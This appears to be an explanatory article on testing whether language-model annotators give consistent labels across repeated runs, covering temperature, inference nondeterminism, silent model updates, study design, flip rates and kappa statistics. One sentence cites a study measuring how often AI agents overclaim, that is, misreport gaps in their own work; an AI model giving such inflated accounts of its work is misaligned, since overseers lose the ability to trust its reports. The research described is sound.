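# Testing whether a language model gives the same labels when it is run again: repeated runs and mixed-effects analysis

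## Why the same model can label the same item differently

A large language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Researchers use these models as annotators by giving them an instruction and a text, and the model returns a label, grade or rating. For example, models label tweets for offensive language, mark essays and grade the answers of other AI systems. Human annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so psychologists and survey researchers long ago developed ways to measure how far to trust a label. Most of those methods also apply to language models, because a model can also give the same text different labels.

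Suppose a researcher is studying how support staff write to customers. The researcher sends a model the reply "As I explained above, you need to click the blue button" with the question "Is this reply condescending? Answer yes or no", and the model outputs "yes". An hour later, the researcher sends the identical message to the same model with the same settings, and it outputs "no", even though nothing has malfunctioned. An *item* is one thing to label, such as this reply. A *run* is one complete pass over all the items with the same model, prompt and settings. *Run-to-run consistency*, which psychologists also call test-retest or intra-rater reliability, is the degree to which repeated runs give each item the same label.

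### From scores to a label

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the user can often choose. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A decoder that always takes the most likely token picks the first one every time. A decoder that samples uses a pseudo-random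 number to pick tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks one of the other three more than a third of the time. A lower temperature favours high-scoring tokens more strongly, so the first token's probability is 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

For a yes/no label the arithmetic gets simpler, because only the gap between two scores matters. If the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by $g$, the probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, and two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Compare a borderline reply, with a gap of 0.4, and a fairly clear one, with a gap of 4:

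| Chance that two runs disagree | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline reply (gap 0.4) | 43% | 48% | 50% |
| Fairly clear reply (gap 4) | 0.07% | 3.5% | 21% |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates disagreement on the clear reply but barely reduces it on the borderline one. The amount of run-to-run variation therefore depends heavily on how many borderline items a collection holds, and a question like "is this condescending?" probably produces many. Published results fit this, though the comparison is loose because they come from different models. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a model checked listings for errors such as wrong publisher names, a mostly factual task, and gave the same answer in all five runs for 99% of 200 items at a temperature of 0.7. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o labeled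 distorted patterns of thinking in texts. With one of the two prompts, the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, and 0.78 and 0.63 at 0.5.

Many models write out their reasoning before they give the label. The model computes the scores for each token from the text so far, including the tokens the decoder has already picked, so a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different label at the end. The formula $2p(1-p)$ still holds, but $p$ is now an average over all the explanations the model could have written, so a single pair of scores is not enough to calculate it.

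### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Turning sampling off reduces the variation between runs, by an amount that differs a lot from model to model. This is done by setting the temperature to zero, which software usually treats as an instruction to choose the most likely token, since dividing by zero is undefined. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had language models score school essays several times each at a temperature of 0.7, and repeated part of the work at zero with eleven of them. Depending on the model, between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scorings came from the sampling temperature. At zero, one model gave identical scores every time, while the others still varied somewhat. Temperature mainly added scatter around each model's average score, which changed by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

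Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran six models on a data-analysis task, ten times per configuration. They could not set a custom temperature for GPT-5-mini, and could set one for GPT-5.2 only with its built-in reasoning switched off. Even when they could set the temperature to zero, the ten outputs did not always match.

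The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the hardware splits up its long sums. The scores for one request therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main cause. It describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,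 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

With new routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Someone who labels through a company's paid service usually can't turn on such an option. Differences in hardware and low-level software also make outputs vary, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) disputes the common belief that temperature zero, a fixed random seed and one request at a time guarantee the same output.

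The Feynman test is partly reassuring for labelling, because rounding errors are tiny and, at temperature zero, can change a one-word label only where "yes" and "no" are almost tied. Such ties do occur. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that "border inputs", prompts on which a minute change in the model strongly alters the output, are easy to find for most commercial models.

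### Neighbouring items and silent updates

Sampling and rounding vary even when the researcher repeats everything exactly. Two further sources come from things that changed without anyone intending it.

To save money, researchers often put several items into one prompt. The model then labels each item in a context that includes the other items and the labels it has already given. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets, sometimes singly and sometimes six to a prompt. Grouping cut the cost by about 76%. It also lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models while lowering it in four. The groups stayed the same from run to run, so these shifts are an effect of the design. If a researcher reshuffles the groups before each run, the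 same effect becomes run-to-run variation that is hard to tell apart from the effect of sampling. Even with fixed groups, a chance difference in the first label can affect the five that follow.

Labels can also differ because the provider has changed the software, the hardware or the model itself while keeping the model's name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 commercial access points and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary constantly for the reasons above, so the researchers looked for jumps far outside each access point's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 access points. All but three affected models whose weights are public, which might be expected to stay the same, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 access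 points. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two providers replied to questions without giving details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The risk is small when both runs take place in one afternoon, but when they are three months apart, an update can be mistaken for ordinary inconsistency, or ordinary inconsistency for an update.

### Four criteria for a labelling system

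Even if the researcher fixes all this and each reply gets the same label in all five runs, the labels could still be useless. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets out four criteria for judging work done with generative AI. Labels on the condescension task can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

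*Validity* is whether the output measures the right thing. A model that marks every curt reply as condescending measures curtness instead of condescension. The task force treats validity as a precondition, since without it a good score on anything else has no clear meaning. *Performance* is how well the model does the job by some concrete measure, such as agreement with trained human coders on a few hundred replies. The task force wants researchers to set the acceptable threshold before they start. *Reliability* is whether the same process, repeated under the same conditions, gives consistent results. *Sensitivity* is whether the results hold up under reasonable changes, such as a reworded question, a different model or six replies to a prompt.

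Repeated runs of one design measure its reliability, not how sensitive the labels are to changes in the design. In the tweet experiment, Reiter and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.91 between repeated runs of one design and 0.76 between designs. Fields use these terms differently, which causes some confusion. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, follows psychological testing and also counts agreement between equivalent prompts as reliability, calling it "parallel-forms equivalence".

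Silent updates are hard to classify in this scheme, because the provider changes the model while the researcher keeps the conditions the same. Rothschild and colleagues count stability over time as part of reliability, and advise anyone who labels over a long period to relabel a fixed reference set at intervals. Sunkavalli tested a similar method on five model version changes. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of them with high probability, but detecting the one with the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

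### The statistics behind a comparison of runs

Comparing runs properly takes a handful of statistical ideas. The condescension task can supply an example for each.

*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a reply is "yes" with probability 0.6, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.41. Log-odds are zero when the odds are even and have no upper or lower limit, so an analyst can add effects together without getting a probability above 1. When "yes" and "no" are the only two options, the log-odds of "yes" equal the difference between the two raw scores ("yes" minus "no") divided by the temperature.

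*Logistic regression* predicts the log-odds of a yes/no outcome as a sum of effects. If a language model labels 200 of 1,000 replies condescending in run 1 and 220 in run 2, the log-odds are −1.39 and −1.27. The regression's starting value is −1.39 and the effect of run 2 is +0.12, so the odds of a condescending label are about 13% higher in run 2.

That calculation treats the 2,000 labels as separate pieces of evidence, but the second label for a reply mostly repeats the first. Lin lists this mistake, called pseudoreplication, among the common failures of research with language models. Analysts can correct it by giving each item its own baseline in a *mixed* model, which is a regression with both fixed and random effects. A *fixed effect* is one that the analyst wants to know for its own sake, like the +0.12 for run 2. A *random effect* treats a set of units as a sample from a larger population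 and estimates how widely they vary. Replies suit this treatment because the analyst isn't interested in any particular one. With a *random intercept* for each item, "Thanks, that helps" might have a baseline log-odds of −5 and the blue-button reply a baseline of 0.4. Adding 0.12 to both raises the first from a probability of 0.67% to 0.75%, and the second from 60% to 63%.

Whether to use a fixed or a random effect depends on the question. Reiter and colleagues treated the choice of language model as a fixed effect to estimate the difference between particular models, and as a random effect to measure how much that choice adds to the uncertainty of an estimate.

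*Likelihood* is the probability of the data under a given setting of the statistical model. Suppose that ten runs on one reply give a particular sequence of seven "yes" and three "no" labels. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, the probability of that sequence is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, it is $0.7^7 \times 0.3^3$, or about 0.0022, so the data are roughly 2.3 times as likely under 0.7. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means searching for the setting that gives the data the highest probability.

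A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. If the model's true probability of replying "yes" were 0.5, ten runs would split 7–3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 34% of the time, so seven "yes" replies out of ten are weak evidence that the model leans towards "yes". Shuffling is sometimes the easiest way to get a p-value. To test whether two access points serve the same model, Chauvin and colleagues pool the measurements from both, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. A p-value is neither the probability that two runs are the same nor a measure of how far apart they are.

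### Three analyses under one name

A "mixed-effects analysis of variance" on repeated runs can mean any of three procedures, and their results are not interchangeable.

ANOVA can mean a comparison of nested models. The analyst fits a regression with and without a certain term and checks whether adding the term improves the likelihood by more than chance would explain. The comparison is called ANOVA partly because `anova` is the R function that compares two fitted mixed models. It is the natural procedure for yes/no labels, with run as the added term. Reiter and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on a different question, whether the effects of task design differ between language models. For offensive language, adding four parameters gave a test statistic (twice the gain in log-likelihood) of 13,522, where chance alone would give about 4.

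Another is the F-test on numerical scores. Suppose three runs rate 100 replies for condescension from 1 to 7, with averages of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The variance of those averages is 0.01, and multiplying it by the 100 replies gives 1.0. If the variance that remains after accounting for differences between replies and between runs is 0.5, then F is 1.0/0.5, or 2. If the runs did not really differ, F would be 2 or more about 14% of the time.

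The remaining procedure divides the total variation among its sources and reports the shares, or *variance components*, without testing a hypothesis. Sunkavalli did this for twelve models that each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance, and differences between repeated scores from the same model on the same essay accounted for 7.8%. These shares depend on the study's design. A temperature of zero would have lowered the 7.8%, and a set of essays closer in quality would have raised it.

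## Collecting the repeated runs

All three analyses use several labels for each item, collected from runs that the researcher tried to keep identical. The researcher fixes the model version, the prompt and the settings, chooses the items, sends every item to the model in every run, and stores each answer in its own row. Mistakes at this stage are often permanent, because the provider may withdraw the model before anyone notices them.

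### Fix the version, the prompt and the settings

Providers usually offer a model both on a chat website and through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests. Lin recommends the API for reliability tests. The API lets the researcher choose an exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, while a website may add stored memories or custom instructions to the prompt.

Some version names are aliases. A name ending in "latest" points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers requested a model called Jev as "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered in their main runs. They did log it in a stability check on the same day, and all 2,250 answers came from version 1.13.0, so the missing log probably did not affect the results. Many APIs return the name of the version that answered, and saving it takes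 almost no effort.

Services do not always apply settings as documented. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested several commercial services. They got an error for a setting that the documentation said the service would ignore, and an answer 39 times longer than the limit they had set. One service accepted only a temperature of 0.6. One of their own experiments produced 100 answers, none of them usable, because a setting meant to switch off the model's reasoning never reached the service and every answer hit the length limit. A trial with ten or twenty items exposes this kind of fault at almost no cost.

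The prompt also needs to stay the same once the first run has started. Even correcting a comma creates a new design, and comparing runs from before and after the correction mixes the model's reliability with its sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

### Choose the items

The items should be a random sample of the texts that the study will label, because the flip rate (the share of items whose label differs between two runs) depends on the texts as well as the model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of a model judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed on a rerun with nothing altered. The judge was comparing two AI systems chosen because they were almost evenly matched, and the paper predicts fewer changes when one system is plainly better.

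Zhu and Zhang had a model estimate the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, and later repeat the estimates. The probabilities hardly moved, with a median change of 0.007, but the ranking of the four solutions was much less stable. The median rank correlation between the two passes was 0.40, where 1 means the same order. Zhu and Zhang attribute the unstable ranking to their task design, because in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which left nothing to rank.

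A researcher mainly interested in hard cases can collect more of them, as long as they correct for this in the final figure. Suppose 10% of customer replies are borderline, and the researcher tests 200 borderline and 200 clear replies and finds flip rates of 40% and 2%. The raw average is 21%, but the flip rate for the whole collection is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%.

### Run every item in every run

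When both runs cover the same replies, the researcher can compare the two labels given to each reply. If run 1 covers Monday's replies and run 2 covers Tuesday's, a difference in the share of "yes" labels may come from differences between the replies rather than from inconsistent labeling.

Each request should start a fresh session. In a continuing conversation, the model's input includes its earlier labels, and it may copy them.

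Caching can also affect the test, and Lin distinguishes two kinds. *Prompt caching* stores the processed input to save money. It does not affect the test, because the model still generates a new answer. *Response caching* stores the answer itself and returns it whenever the same request arrives, so repeated runs agree perfectly without the model running again. Lin reports that the major providers did not do this at the time of writing, but software that researchers use to connect to a provider may. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a model called Luna judged 82 pairs twice, the second time with the response cache bypassed. The verdicts matched on 71 pairs. With the cache on, they would presumably have matched on all 82. Lin suggests either disabling such a cache or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Disabling it is cleaner because it keeps the prompts identical.

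The test should send as many items per call as the real labelling will, because grouping items can itself shift the labels. Sending one item per call keeps the labels independent of each other and makes the analysis simpler. If cost forces the researcher to group replies, for example six to a prompt, the groups should stay the same in every run unless the real procedure would reshuffle them.

When each call contains one item, the order of the items affects only when each one is sent, not what the model reads. Shuffling that order for each run keeps the same items from always being sent during the provider's busiest hour. The order of the answer options is part of the prompt, so a researcher who shuffles the options to avoid favouring the first one should save the order drawn for each item and reuse it in every run.

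### The temperature of actual use, or zero

The simplest rule is to test at the same temperature as the real labelling, so that the results apply to the labels in the dataset. Many researchers label at temperature zero, however, and they disagree about how useful repeated runs are at that setting.

Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, had three models sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey panel into 22 categories, such as "interest" and "incentive". They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed (the number that starts the pseudo-random generator) and ran everything twice. Mistral NeMo gave identical output both times, while the output of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 differed slightly between runs. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that lies between items rather than between repeated measurements, was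 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 to 0.95 for Llama. That coefficient suits numerical scores, and these categories have no natural order, so we can't tell from it how many answers changed category.

Llama and Mistral both ran on local hardware, but only Mistral gave identical labels on every run, so running a model locally did not guarantee repeatability. Mistral's labels were repeatable but not better. With the simplest prompt, their kappa with the human coders was 0.53, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o.

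*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* deliberately avoids temperature zero. It argues that results at zero would be "trivially consistent", since nobody could tell whether a label recurs because the text strongly supports it or because the decoder allows only one answer. Repeated runs at zero indeed cannot separate these two explanations. The borderline reply with a score gap of 0.4 gets "yes" about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At zero it gets "yes" practically every time, just like a reply on which the model is nearly certain.

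Many systems are not deterministic at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four model judges ten times at temperature zero on one cloud platform. Their flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, a spread that could not have been predicted from the settings. Repeated runs at temperature zero measure the variation that the researcher cannot switch off, and so show whether a colleague with the same prompt could regenerate the dataset. Finding the borderline items requires additional runs at a higher temperature, perhaps on a subset. Each of those runs should use a different seed, because a fixed seed can make the decoder repeat the same random draws.

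### Hours apart or days apart

Zhu and Zhang provide the most direct evidence on spacing repeated runs. They wanted to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and they set a stability requirement in advance. The model did not meet it in either of their two campaigns, which involved 52,988 request attempts in total. In the second campaign, the model ranked ten candidate solutions at temperature zero, and the researchers sent the same 100 requests again at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, and 78% were.

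They first attributed this to the overnight gap, then tested that explanation by sending the 100 requests ten more times, in five passes a day on two days, with at least two hours between passes.

| Median share of identical rankings | Passes on the same day | Passes on different days |
|---|---|---|
| First test (2 days, 1,000 calls) | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Replication (5 days, 2,500 calls) | 81.5% | 81.0% |

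Zhu and Zhang decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 3 percentage points as no day effect, and both differences were 0.5 points. Two passes on the same day could therefore have produced the original 78%. Three other commercial services also showed no day effect, with same-day medians between 74% and 88%.

These percentages are less alarming for anyone who labels texts than they look, because they describe rankings, which change much more easily than yes/no labels. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairwise comparisons, and a single swap makes the ranking count as different. In the original replay, the top candidate was the same in 95% of cases and 98.6% of pairwise comparisons agreed, which is closer to what a yes/no labeller would see. Zhu and Zhang stress that the two failed tests are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replayed requests, so the 52,988 attempts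 are not the sample size.

To measure ordinary noise, a researcher can therefore collect all the runs in one day and lose little. There are still two reasons to spread them out. First, the same-day median in the five-day replication ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and the records gave no way to identify the worst day in advance. Second, a week of testing reveals little about a project that lasts for months, because the provider may update the model in that time. An easy compromise is to do two runs a few hours apart on one day and a third on another day. If the third run differs from the first two much more than they differ from each other, something has probably changed. A project that lasts for months also needs the regular relabelling of a fixed set that Rothschild and colleagues advise.

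Labels may vary little even when the runs are spread over a long period. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, spread 50 runs over 50 days, with a different seed for each run. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a financial text was forward-looking. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini each gave more than 92% of the sentences the same label in all 50 runs.

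Server load can matter more than the time between runs. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on a type of server that should give the same result at any batch size. Between passes, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89% matched when eight other streams of requests were running. A researcher who plans to send hundreds of requests in parallel should also test with hundreds in parallel.

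The researcher should also finish each run before starting the next. If the model changes between run 1 and run 2, a test for a difference between runs can detect it. If the researcher instead sends the first reply three times, then the second reply three times, and so on, any change affects all three runs equally and the test cannot detect it.

### Store one row per item and run

The finished table has one row for each combination of item and run, so 400 replies in three runs give 1,200 rows. An extract for the condescension task might look like this:

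| Item | Run | Sent (UTC) | Version returned | Raw output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 Dec, 09:14 | 2026-09-30 | Yes | yes |
| 17 | 2 | 1 Dec, 13:02 | 2026-09-30 | No. | no |
| 18 | 1 | 1 Dec, 09:14 | 2026-09-30 | No | no |
| 18 | 2 | 1 Dec, 13:03 | 2026-09-30 | I cannot tell without the earlier messages. | unusable |

The table should have one row for each reply in each run, with columns for the time and model version of each answer. A spreadsheet with one column per run has no natural place for these, and software for mixed logistic regression is usually designed for the longer layout. Other columns should hold the exact prompt or a code that identifies it, the temperature, the seed, the number of retries, and, if several replies shared a prompt, the group and position of each.

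Researchers need to save the raw output with each label, because the script that extracts the label can be wrong. For example, a script that looks for the letters "no" will find them in "I cannot tell" and record a "no". If only the label is saved, this mistake looks like the model's own judgement. Saving the raw text lets the researcher correct the script and extract the labels again.

Some services also return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the server's configuration. It is worth saving, but it doesn't reliably show whether outputs will match. Zhu and Zhang found that two services left it empty and one returned 19 different values in a day. On a fourth, the fingerprint never changed, but only 88% of rankings matched.

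### How many items

Suppose the true flip rate is 12% and the researcher compares two runs. With $n$ items, the observed flip rate will fall within the following range in about 95% of samples, where $f$ is the true rate:

$$f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

| Items | Range for the observed flip rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6% to 18.4% |
| 400 | 8.8% to 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% to 14.0% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for the flip rate takes four times as many items. A hundred items are enough to distinguish a flip rate of 12% from one of 40%, but not from one of 8%.

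In practice the researcher knows only the observed flip rate and wants an interval around it. The Wilson method, which Zhu and Zhang use for some of their results, is more reliable than the formula above when flips are rare. For 12 flips in 100 items, it gives an interval of 7.0% to 19.8%. For no flips in 100 items, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval extends to 3.7%. Mistral repeated all 5,072 of its survey answers exactly, which is much stronger evidence of a low flip rate, with an upper limit of about 0.08%.

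### What a third and a tenth run add

If $k$ of $R$ runs label an item "yes", the share of run pairs that disagree about it is $2k(R-k)/(R(R-1))$. The flip rate is the average of this share over all items. Three runs give three pairs and ten runs give 45, but the pairs share runs, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent comparisons.

How much less depends on where the flips occur. Assume that 24% of the replies are pure coin tosses and the model is certain about the rest, which gives a flip rate of 12%. The 95% margins are then:

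| Design | Calls | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, 2 runs | 800 | ±3.2 |
| 400 items, 3 runs | 1,200 | ±2.5 |
| 600 items, 2 runs | 1,200 | ±2.6 |
| 400 items, 10 runs | 4,000 | ±2.1 |
| 2,000 items, 2 runs | 4,000 | ±1.4 |

A third run is about as useful as spending the same money on new items. Ten runs would be a poor use of calls, since even an unlimited number of runs on these 400 items would leave a margin of ±2.1. This is because flips seem to cluster on certain items. When Jev judged the same pairs five times, the only verdicts that changed were on pairs whose average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. If replies instead varied slightly on every item, ten runs would reduce the margin to ±1.3.

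Extra runs are more useful for finding out which items get inconsistent labels. If a reply is equally likely to be labeled "yes" or "no", two runs have a 50% chance of missing the inconsistency, three runs have a 25% chance, and ten runs have a 0.2% chance. Inconsistency is harder to detect when one label is more likely. A reply that gets "yes" 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting the same label in all of three runs, and a 35% chance in all of ten.

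A third run also allows a majority vote on a yes/no label when the first two runs disagree. Wang and Wang found that most of the gain in consistency came from combining three to five runs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged 774 cases eight times each for how honestly AI agents had reported the gaps in their work. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so the extra runs changed few labels for that judge.

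Recommendations for the number of runs vary. Ayyagari calls for at least five reruns of a model judge. Lin suggests either 5 to 100 runs or a stopping rule fixed in advance, such as continuing until the 95% interval for an average score on a five-point scale is within ±0.2. If the only goal is to estimate the flip rate of a yes/no label, three runs over several hundred items are a sensible default.

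Before seeing any results, the researcher should decide how many runs to do and how to combine them. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep the run that supports the hypothesis, a practice Wang and Wang call "G-hacking". Von der Heyde and colleagues guarded against this by using the first of their two runs for every analysis of accuracy, whether or not it was the better one.

### Unusable outputs

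An answer may contain no valid label because the model refuses, chooses two options, invents a new one or reaches its output limit. In the cognitive-distortion study, GPT-4 returned labels such as "Procrastination" and "Paranoia" that were not on the list, and the researchers grouped them all as "Others". With one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, they counted 207 such labels from GPT-4 but only 2 from GPT-4o.

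Dropping these cases can remove a particular kind of item. In the German study, GPT-4o failed to assign a single category to 220 of the 5,072 answers in its first pass with the simplest prompt. Human coders had put 219 of them in the "no reason" category, which covered replies like "don't know" and "???". Excluding them would have made GPT-4o look better on the answers it handled worst. Von der Heyde and colleagues kept them as an explicit "NA" category.

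Counting two unusable outputs as agreement is just as misleading. In Zhu and Zhang's comparison, one service gave the same malformed answer, word for word, to one of the 100 requests in all ten passes, so its outputs matched perfectly but contained no label. The way malformed answers are counted can change the result considerably. On the server that Zhu and Zhang ran themselves, the share of matching rankings was 98.7% when they left out malformed answers and 92.8% when they counted them as disagreements.

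Suppose a model labels 1,000 replies in each of two runs. It gives 950 of them a usable label both times, and the label changes for 95 of those. Of the remaining 50, 20 have one unusable output and 30 have two. The flip rate is 10.0% if the researcher drops those 50 replies, 11.5% if "unusable" counts as a third label, and 14.5% if all 50 count as disagreements. A report should give the rate of unusable outputs in each run, the flip rate among replies with two usable labels, and at least one of the other two flip rates.

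Preventing unusable answers is better than any of these corrections. Ayyagari lost about 24% of the verdicts from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a pilot that extracted them from free text, and then switched to structured output, a setting that restricts the answer to the listed options. This forces a model that would have answered "I cannot tell" to pick a side, unless "cannot tell" is one of the options. Resending a request is fine if the connection failed and no answer arrived. An unusable answer should stay in the table, because asking again until a usable one arrives hides the failure rate.

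## Measuring how often the runs agree

Before running any statistical test, the researcher should count how many labels changed from one run to the next. A p-value cannot replace that count, because it depends on the number of items as well as the size of the difference. The usual test also detects only a *run effect*, a difference between runs in the overall rate at which the model gives a label, so it misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out. If 30% of the labels change on a rerun, the test is unnecessary because the prompt or the model needs work regardless of the result.

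### Flips and their direction

Suppose a model labels 1,000 customer-support replies as condescending or not, in two runs of the same design:

| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Run 1: no | 60 | 580 | 640 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The two runs agree on 880 of the 1,000 replies (300 condescending and 580 not), so the agreement is 88% and the flip rate is 12%. The model labelled 360 replies condescending in each run, so comparing only the totals would miss the 120 replies that switched labels.

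The direction of the flips is also worth recording. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, call the difference between flips one way and flips the other way the *net shift*. They had models choose papers for a systematic review, with either one paper or 20 in each prompt, so they compared two designs instead of two identical runs. In one review, grouping the papers changed 26.7% of the decisions made by Llama 3.3, an open model, and the net shift was −25.3 percentage points. Nearly all the changes went from "include" to "exclude". In the condescension example, the flip rate is 12% and the net shift is zero, which looks like noise. If a rerun of the same design gave a net shift almost as large as the flip rate, the researcher should suspect a cause such as a model update between the runs.

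### More than two runs

With several runs, the simplest extension is *pairwise agreement*, the share of run pairs that give an item the same label, averaged over the items. For item $i$ in $R$ runs,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

where $n_{ik}$ is the number of runs that gave the item label $k$. A reply with the labels yes, yes and no has one matching pair out of three, so its agreement is 1/3. The flip rate is one minus the average of $A_i$, for any number of labels.

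Many studies instead report the share of items with identical labels in all runs. That share falls as runs are added, even if the model behaves the same throughout. For example, pairwise agreement is 88% if the model picks between two labels at random for 24% of the replies and always gives the same label to each of the rest. In that case, 82% of the replies get the same label in all of three runs, and 76% in all of ten. Pairwise agreement can also be 88% when every reply has the same small chance of an odd label. Three runs then still give 82%, but only 52% of the replies get the same label in all of ten. Shares from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. Wang and Wang found more than 92% of sentences unchanged over 50 runs, which is much harder to achieve than 92% over two.

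In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) had six models sort 428 software problem reports into three classes: bugs caused by the project's own code, bugs caused by something outside it, and reports that describe no bug. Each model ran three times with each of three prompts at a temperature of 0.2. All three runs agreed on 81.5% to 97.2% of the reports, depending on the model and prompt, and at least two agreed on 98.8% or more.

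### Correcting for chance

An agreement of 88% sounds high, but two runs would often agree even if the model ignored the replies altogether. Suppose it said "yes" to a random 36% of the replies in each run. Both runs would say "yes" to 13.0% of them (0.36 × 0.36) and "no" to 41.0% (0.64 × 0.64), so they would agree on 53.9%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the real agreement rises above this level, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

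$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.539}{1 - 0.539} = 0.74$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and random labelling gives about 0. Kappa can also be calculated from the flips. A model that labelled at random would flip 46.1% of the replies, and this one flipped 12%, so kappa is 1 − 12/46.1, or about 0.74.

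Cohen's version calculates $P_e$ from each run's own rates. If run 1 gives label $k$ to a share $p_{1k}$ of the items and run 2 to a share $p_{2k}$, then $P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$. *Fleiss' kappa* handles any number of runs. Its $P_o$ is the average agreement over all pairs of runs, and its $P_e$ is $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$ across all runs. In the study of software reports, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

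Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the rates, rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* (2008). Pooling suits repeated runs because the researcher has no reason to expect the rates to differ systematically between runs. In practice, the choice between the two kappas rarely matters. If 20 of the 120 flips went from yes to no and 100 from no to yes, Cohen's kappa would be 0.741 and Fleiss' 0.740. Neither would show that run 2 labelled 80 more replies as condescending than run 1, so the results need a separate line for the net shift.

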